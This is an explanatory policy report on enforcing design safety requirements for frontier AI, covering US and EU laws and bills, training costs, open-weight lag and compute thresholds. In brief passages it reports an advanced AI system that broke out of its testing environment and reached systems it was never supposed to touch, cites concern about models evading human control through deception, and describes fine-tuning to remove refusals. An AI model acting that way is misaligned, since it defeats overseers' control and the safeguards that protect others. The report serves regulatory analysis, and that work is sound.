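# Enforcing safety requirements on AI developers, including those outside the law

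## What design safety requirements are and whom they must reach

A design safety requirement is a legal duty to build a protective property into an AI system, or into the way a company develops it. Aircraft makers have long had such duties. For AI they are new and few, and they apply mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists ways such a model might be dangerous. The model could enable a non-expert to design and synthesise a biological or chemical weapon, give its users unprecedented means of cyberattack, spread disinformation tailored to each reader, or evade human control through deception.

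Developers already take measures against these dangers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document on how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. The report found that most such efforts remain voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Developers can opt out of voluntary measures, but a legal duty is supposed to bind everyone who can build or alter a dangerous model. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on how such models are made.

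### How developers train, release and alter a model

Training begins with a very large body of text and computer code. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word, or part of a word, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model weights, until the predictions improve. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Few organisations can afford the computing this requires, and lawmakers usually identify a frontier model by the amount of that computing, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers can add safeguards even at this stage, for instance by filtering out instructions for making pathogens before the model trains on the text.

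After the initial training, the developer refines the raw model into something useful. This stage, called post-training, is where a model typically learns to refuse dangerous requests. It also adds a growing share of the capabilities that make those refusals necessary. Bengio and colleagues reported that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as having the model use more computing while it works out an answer.

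The developer can then release the model in two ways. If it offers a chatbot, or an interface that other companies' software can send requests to, the weights stay on computers the developer controls. It can filter requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Nobody can recall the copies, and those safeguards depend on whether the people who download the model choose to apply them.

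An AI system can also cause harm before its release, so a safeguard switched on only at launch can come too late. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a July press release from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, his colleague Erin Houchin described an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch.

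Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, but someone else can use the same technique to train away the model's refusals. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires many of the stronger model's answers but no access to its weights, and the new model may not inherit the original's safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues warned that models may spread rapidly and so allow people to get round safeguards, and both techniques contribute to this problem.

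### What a requirement looks like

A shutdown mechanism is the plainest example of a design safety requirement. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies behind the strongest models to keep a working means of slowing, pausing or switching off a system, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). An engineer could demonstrate this single property to an inspector. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but that power concerns the use of the switch, and only the duty to have one is a design requirement. The duty is hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer has no switch for copies on other people's machines.

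A duty to make models refuse dangerous requests is harder to define. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies voluntarily added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A law requiring such refusals would have to specify how much testing is enough and how reliably a model must refuse. Anderljung and colleagues proposed basing the requirements on each model's assessed risk, so that a developer might release one model freely, release another only after extra post-training to make it less likely to follow risky instructions, and not release a third.

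Other requirements cover how AI is developed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". On their reading, CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The protection comes from how the company works, and an inspector with only the finished model could hardly tell whether people had overseen its development.

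Duties to publish documents or report accidents are not design requirements in this sense, although a company that must describe its safeguards in public has a reason to have some. Most American law on AI safety so far imposes these lighter duties. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI defends that choice by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, while transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That argument is reasonable for firms that make commitments, but it offers no way to restrain a builder who has made none.

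### The three building blocks

Much of the present debate goes back to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, with the caution that not every author endorsed every claim. They saw three difficulties peculiar to frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can arise without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and capabilities spread. Against these they proposed what they called building blocks for regulation:

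1. Standards. Government, industry and others would set safety standards together and revise them quickly enough to keep pace with the technology. The authors suggested a first set: thorough risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions that follow from the assessed risk, and continued monitoring after release.
2. Registration and reporting. Developers would disclose what they are building, and whistleblowers would have legal protection, so that the regulator can see into a process that otherwise happens behind closed doors.
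3. Mechanisms for compliance. These run from voluntary certification, through an authority with power to identify and punish breaches, to a licence (a government permission) for releasing a frontier model and possibly for developing one.

Standards, a register and penalties depend on one another. Without a register, a regulator does not know which developers to hold to its standards, and without penalties it can do little except watch. The paper describes self-regulation as an important first step that probably would not be enough, but it also warns that heavy rules could stifle innovation.

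Three years later, the building blocks are easy to recognise in the bills before Congress. Hashim and colleagues found the same basic structure in the three most serious ones: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a government power to block dangerous ones. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act likewise combines reports on new models and safety incidents with licensed independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess a developer's safety measures, according to its official summary (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The SAFE AI draft would also allow CAISI to demand limits on how fast capabilities grow. This closely resembles a stricter idea that the 2023 paper suggested only for the future: avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next.

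The scheme still has two weaknesses. Its authors conceded that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law. They defined it by what a model might be able to do, because many of their safety practices apply before anyone knows what it can do, and suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify such models. They also wrote that their proposals aimed at "a particular subset of resource-intensive AI efforts". Registers, audits and licences depend on the developer being large enough for regulators to notice, and many people who can alter a model are not.

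### Five groups of developers

Developers differ less in what the law demands of them than in how firmly it can hold them. Five groups are worth keeping apart.

1. Large firms that comply. The law has its best hold here, because these firms have known premises, revenue to lose and staff who can testify.
2. Firms that the rules cover but that resist. The regulator has the same powers over them, but each use of those powers costs it time, evidence and perhaps a lawsuit.
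3. People who alter open-weight models. The law can forbid what they do but seldom find them doing it, so its firmer hold is on the company that decides whether to publish the weights.
4. Criminals who build or adapt models for illegal ends. The law can punish those whom the police catch, but a duty to register will not trouble someone already planning a fraud.
5. Secret projects and developers in other countries. A national regulator has little or no direct hold on them and must work through the chips they need, the markets they want to enter, or agreements with other governments.

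An unlicensed developer is anyone who builds or alters a model without a permission or registration that the law requires. Most would come from the last three groups, but a firm that ignored a licensing rule would also count.

The first two groups are tiny. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, put roughly five companies in the top tier of the July FRONTIER text. Membership of the groups can also change, since a firm can comply with current rules while working against future ones. Anthropic signed a White House safety accord in September 2026. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. It called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Hashim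 advocates strong rules, and lobbying for a mild law is different from breaking a strict one. Still, the firms with the most to lose from a requirement have the means to shape it before any regulator has to enforce it.

No one knows how many people belong to the other groups. Bengio and colleagues called the misuse of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, but found limited systematic data on its extent. Those cases also count people who use AI for crime, only some of whom will have altered a model, let alone built one. The boundary with the fifth group is blurred because both malicious actors and groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations, according to AI companies' security analyses cited in the same report.

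### Laws and proposals in December 2026

Binding law exists in the European Union and in three American states. The EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models date from 2 August 2025, according to the policy newsletter The Framework (2026). California followed that year with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation to matter well beyond the state. SB 53 soon influenced New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the state's RAISE Act with verbatim language from the California law, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. GRIP's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) rated the Illinois framework the strongest in the country at the time.

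The only arrangement in operation in Washington is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the September 2026 accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a continuation of self-regulation, with four points centered on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the signatories are now to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

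The federal bills appear to be moving quickly. Targeted News Service, which republishes congressional press releases, carried announcements of the text of two of them on consecutive days in December.

| Measure | Sponsors or signatories | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | Law; duties on general-purpose model providers since August 2025 | The Framework |
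| SB 53 | California | Law since 2025 | Ziosi |
| RAISE Act | New York | Law | AEI |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Law since 2026 | AEI |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Voluntary; in effect since September 2026 | Duball |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat); July version also Obernolte (Republican) | House bill of July 2026, since revised | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft of 2 December | Targeted News Service |
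| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Senate bill of 3 December | Targeted News Service |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | House bill of July 2026 | Office of Congressman Ted Lieu |

Federal proposals changed their treatment of state AI laws within a few months. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year clause restricting state laws. Their July FRONTIER text still promised a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork. By December, Hashim and colleagues reported that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would override stronger state laws. If one of them passes in that form, a large developer in California will answer to both federal and state regulators. But passage is uncertain. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will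 introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three other AI bills in the Senate, including a separate kill-switch proposal, and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

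## How the cost of development limits who can build advanced AI

Only a handful of firms can build frontier models, mainly because training one is so expensive, and the cost rises each year. But the cost of matching any particular model falls each year as methods improve and chips become cheaper, so builders who could not afford a level of capability when it first appeared can often afford it later. A regulator therefore starts with a few large firms to supervise, while the number of people able to build what those firms built some years earlier keeps growing.

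### The rising cost of a leading model

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. The largest training run in its published findings, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Firms seldom disclose the figure for newer models. If the trend held, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, though individual models can fall well below the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

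Growth in training compute may also slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Leading runs should reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. After that, developers must either use more chips at once or accept slower growth.

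Spending is easier to document than training runs. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). Anthropic's filing also includes plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

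That last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also estimates how much computing each of the five largest frontier developers uses. The estimates are given in H100s, an Nvidia chip that has become a common unit for measuring computing power. They cover research, training and running finished models for customers.

| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
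|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

A developer with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Nobody outside this group of five is known to have as much computing power for frontier work. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have far less to reinvest.

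Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to users other than the frontier developers. A newcomer lacks the money to gather enough of it for one project and to keep paying for it before customers bring in revenue. A typical data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even the leading developers plan to build far more than their profits would cover. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops this expansion. Investors who will back a company with Anthropic's sales may not back one with no sales.

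### What a training run costs

Lawmakers count computing in FLOP, while a would-be developer has to count in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a simple formula to get from one to the other:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum it reaches in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

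A training run of 10^26 FLOP, one of the thresholds that lawmakers use to identify frontier models, would cost about $160 million if the developer rented chips at $2 an hour each. This assumes chips with the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running at 35% utilisation. Each chip would then perform about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would need about 80 million chip-hours. On the same assumptions, training Grok 4 would have cost about $800 million.

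The assumptions are favourable. Denain and Wu allowed for utilisation between 15% and 35% and for prices between $1.50 and $3. The same run costs about $120 million at 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50, and about $560 million at 15% and $3. Utilisation is even lower in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. As developers shift more effort to post-training, the same number of FLOP will tend to cost more.

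The cost of the final training run also excludes the work that led to it. Before training the model it will release, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never publishes. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. To see whether other firms had the same pattern, Denain and Wu compared the research spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, declared in their share-sale documents with the estimated cost of training the models each firm released about three months later. Final runs made up 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

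At those shares, a final run of $160 million would go with roughly $700 million to $1.7 billion of research computing, plus salaries. The estimate is rough because the shares describe a firm's whole research budget over a year rather than the history of one model, but it does show how much a pioneer spends on failed approaches.

A follower might avoid many of them. It can read published methods, hear rumours, study how a rival's model behaves, or train on that model's answers. MiniMax's higher share would fit this account, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But much of MiniMax's training went into its video generator, Hailuo. Without Hailuo, its share falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's, and Z.ai's share was never much higher than that. Denain and Wu called the evidence on followers inconclusive, and three firms are too few to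 settle the question. The saving is plausible, but nobody has measured its size.

### The falling cost of catching up

A developer who is willing to wait can train a model as capable as the one in the example for less money, because better training methods and data reduce the FLOP required and better chips reduce the price of each FLOP. Epoch AI's longer-run estimates are a threefold gain a year from methods (range 2 to 6) and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware (range 1.25 to 1.47). With gains of 3 and 1.37, the cost falls by a factor of 4.1 each year, from $160 million to about $39 million after one year, $9.5 million after two and $2.3 million after three.

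If leading developers use five times as much computing each year while methods become three times more efficient, matching last year's best model costs about a fifteenth as much as building this year's. Cheaper hardware does not change that ratio, because it lowers costs for leaders and followers alike.

The hardware rate is fairly well established, but analysts disagree about the rate for methods, and the threefold figure now looks low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is about ten times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and fifty. The table applies his figures to the $160 million model, with the hardware gain held at 1.37.

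| Yearly gain from methods and data | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $58 million | $21 million | $7.8 million |
| 3× | $39 million | $9.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 10× | $12 million | $850,000 | $62,000 |
| 50× | $2.3 million | $34,000 | $500 |

Even at the slowest rate, the cost of the model falls below $10 million in just under three years. At Ho's best guess, this takes about thirteen months. The $500 in the last row is a poor basis for planning because it would require an extreme rate to persist for three years.

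Ho puts little trust in the numbers. Published estimates, including their margins of error, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One common method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing, and fit a line to them. Often only a few models qualify, and in extreme cases the line has implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Another method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, but one such analysis, which Ho co-wrote, assumed that all developers were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill criticized that assumption and argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

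Small builders may benefit less than these averages suggest, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. In one experiment Ho describes, replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that amount. Small experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, 2026) also suggest that small builders benefit less. The experiments combined the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain is less than a doubling per year. But the runs stopped at 10^19 FLOP, ten million times smaller than the run in the example,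 and the experiments did not cover post-training.

Followers, however, can reduce their costs by distilling a stronger model, because they do not have to rediscover what that model learned. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of the computing. This helps explain why the cost of catching up can fall faster than the leaders' own methods improve. The saving depends partly on whether leading firms let outsiders collect their models' answers in bulk.

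The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of how well its models, before post-training, predict a fixed body of unseen computer code, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure is called loss, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for the evaluation group METR, uses these data to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. If better methods caused much of the acceleration and those methods spread, estimates from earlier years are too low.

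In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing within a few months. That would make the jump partly a one-off. Under either explanation, the data cover only one leading firm, and loss falls both when a firm spends more and when it spends more efficiently, so the data cannot be used to estimate how fast the cost of catching up is falling. A prudent regulator would treat threefold as the slow case and write rules that would still work at tenfold.

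All of these are costs of training. The price of running a finished model is separate, and in some cases it has been falling even faster. According to Epoch AI, the price of the same performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared running prices when it had models attack a simulated company network. A long attempt cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far into the network. Training costs determine who can create a capability, but someone who downloads a finished model pays only to run it and perhaps a modest amount to fine-tune it.

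### How far open models lag behind

For people who modify downloaded models, and for most criminals, the cost of a training run matters less than how soon someone else pays for one and publishes the weights. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The size of the lag depends a good deal on which benchmarks the tester chooses.

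*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, measures how long after a closed model first passed a given score on a benchmark an open model did the same. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are kept private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. The authors speculate that the lag on real work is longer still, because closed developers learn more from paying customers. They also note that some outside services run open models badly, which would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long.

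Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two recent Anthropic models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a government evaluation by CAISI, reports that the model scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished software task, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged it to be the strongest open-weight model at the time and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

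Hacking ability matters especially to a regulator, and estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier are closer together here. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next version of Z.ai's model. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap across all kinds of task had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese firm DeepSeek published its R1 model. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April 2026.

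Models that run on home computers lag the frontier by a little more. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months before. The practical lag was probably longer, because small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, and the figure is now more than a year old. Still, the card is within a household's budget, and no supervisor of large data centres will notice its purchase.

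A government has roughly six months to a year between the first appearance of a dangerous capability at a firm it supervises and the arrival of something similar on computers it cannot inspect. This is much less time than one would expect from training costs alone. At the slow rate of cost decline, a small group would have to wait about three years to train the $160 million model for $2.3 million, but it need not wait if a well-funded developer publishes an equivalent first.

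### What a small number of developers means for a regulator

An inspectorate can assign a permanent team to each of five companies, but not to each of five thousand. These companies are also hard to hide, because researchers track the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A regulator that doubted what a developer reported could check with the developer's cloud provider.

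Developers that raise capital by selling shares to the public must describe their spending under securities law, whatever AI law requires. Denain and Wu could analyze MiniMax and Z.ai only because both firms had gone public, and expect to learn more from the listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic.

Still, the few firms that can build advanced AI are visible but can keep a great deal private. Epoch AI used power disclosures, financial filings and outside analysts' work, but could only estimate Google DeepMind's computing at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. A regulator needs legal power to require a firm to disclose what it is training.

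Concentration also has drawbacks. The heads of a few companies decide which capabilities to build, how quickly, and who may use them, and voters have little say. The same companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write good rules. When OpenAI released its loss data in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that loss become a common measure for comparing developers and a basis for shared safety standards. The proposal may well be sound, and OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by making it. But the standards would bind OpenAI itself, and few outsiders have the data to judge whether another measure would be stricter. Anthropic raises the same problem more directly by circulating its own draft bill.

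The leading firms also depend on one another. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an order that shut down one company's data centres could interrupt a competitor's service and its customers' work. A government may hesitate to use a power with such wide effects, and the firms' lawyers will cite those effects when opposing an order.

Having only a few firms at the frontier makes enforcement easier, and a regulator would be unwise to wait until there are more before building up staff and sources of information that do not depend on the firms' goodwill. Reducing the firms' power is harder. Licences might shrink the group further, while helping new competitors reach the frontier would weaken the current leaders but give inspectors more companies to watch.

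## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

Lawmakers need a general test for which developers to cover, because a law that named the five leading firms would soon be out of date. The test has to cover firms able to build a dangerous model and leave out universities, small software companies and hobbyists. Lawmakers can look at how much computing a developer uses in training, how much it spends, how much it earns, or what the finished model can do. Each measure misses some developers, so lawmakers often combine them.

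### What each test measures

Training compute is the usual starting point for deciding which models to cover. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain why. Compute roughly tracks performance, every model needs it for training, and it can be measured objectively. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. The early estimate is especially useful for design requirements, because a developer that expects to cross the threshold can prepare safeguards before the model exists. But compute is an imprecise guide to harm, and better methods can sharply reduce the amount an advanced model needs. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold only to identify models for closer scrutiny, and would include a way to update it.

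The numbers chosen for compute thresholds are rough guesses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill's supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in machine-learning research to suggest that models above 10^26 are especially likely to be catastrophic.

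A company's spending on research and development shows how seriously it is trying to reach the frontier, whatever training method it uses, and accountants can check the amount. But a developer that copies others' methods can get close to the frontier on a much smaller budget.

Revenue is even easier to check, and it indicates whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. But it has little to do with danger, because a company can train a frontier model on its investors' money long before it sells anything.

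A test of measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers worry about. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan also wanted regulation to help the public find out whether the dangers are real, which a law cannot do if it applies only after someone has demonstrated them. In addition, a developer whose duties depend on its test results has a reason not to test thoroughly.

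### The lines in current laws and in the FRONTIER bill

The EU sets the lowest compute threshold. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring it under the Act's rules on systemic risk. No revenue or spending test applies. The European Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities to be equivalent.

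As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, also starts at 10^26 but adds two higher tiers. To enter either one, a developer must pass tests of revenue and spending, each totalled over the preceding 36 months and across affiliated companies. The duties, listed in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, accumulate from tier to tier.

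| FRONTIER tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
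| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organisation |

These figures are from July and may have changed. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in committee, with the introduced text as the latest version. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. The sponsors have since revised the text of the FRONTIER Act. The change that Hashim and colleagues reported in December concerned state laws.

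### Four invented developers

Suppose that four developers each offer a model in both Europe and the United States.

- A large laboratory has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Over three years it has earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI development.
- A start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Over three years it has spent $3 billion and earned $40 million.
- A foreign laboratory has trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.
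- A small group has downloaded an open-weight model, which its original developer trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and has fine-tuned it with another 10^22 FLOP.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER bill, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | All duties | Very large tier |
| Start-up | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties only | Lowest tier only |
| Foreign laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | Outside | Outside |
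| Small group | Probably outside | Unclear | Unclear |

The start-up has spent three times the minimum for the large tier, and its model is at twice the compute threshold. It stays in the lowest tier because its revenue is a little over $10 million below the minimum. It must therefore publish a transparency report but needs no safety framework, registration or yearly audit. The revenue test presumably exists to spare small businesses, but a company with $3 billion to spend is not small. If the bill required either the revenue or the spending, instead of both, the start-up would move into the large tier. The top tier also requires both, so a company that spent $15 billion and had $4 billion in revenue would avoid independent verification.

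The foreign laboratory is exempt because its training run fell 20% below the bill's compute threshold. Its location does not exempt it, since the bill covers anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the laboratory's model could match one that took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, which would have been well above the threshold.

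The small group is the hardest to classify. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts the computing for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the total covers all of a model's training, no matter who did it, the group now has a frontier model of just over 3 × 10^26 FLOP and must publish a transparency report like a large laboratory. If each developer counts only its own computing, the group has used a ten-thousandth of the threshold and has no obligations. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has itself trained such a model, or started to, which favours the lenient reading but doesn't settle the question. SB 53 has nearly the same wording on fine-tuning.

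Other lawmakers have tried to set a separate threshold for people who modify models. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests treating a modifier as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the small group, a third would be 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $160 million at the chip prices used earlier, while its actual fine-tuning would cost about $16,000.

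Both rules rightly exempt a hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes, but they also exempt someone who trains away a model's refusals, because that takes very little computing. A compute threshold for modifiers can't separate the two, since they use about the same amount. To cover the second, lawmakers have to prohibit removing refusals or put the duty on the company that publishes the weights.

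### How a compute line goes wrong

As training methods improve, dangerous models can be built with less compute and gradually fall below a fixed threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today with less than 10^26 FLOP after about eighteen months. If it grows tenfold each year, that would take about eight months. Falling below the EU's lower threshold would take about three and a half years at the slower rate and twenty months at the faster one.

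Distillation shortens these times because the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the total for the model that learns from it. If DistilBERT's ratio of about 3% held for a frontier model, which nobody has shown, a distilled copy of the large laboratory's model would need about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's rules would still cover the copy, but neither California's rules nor the FRONTIER bill would.

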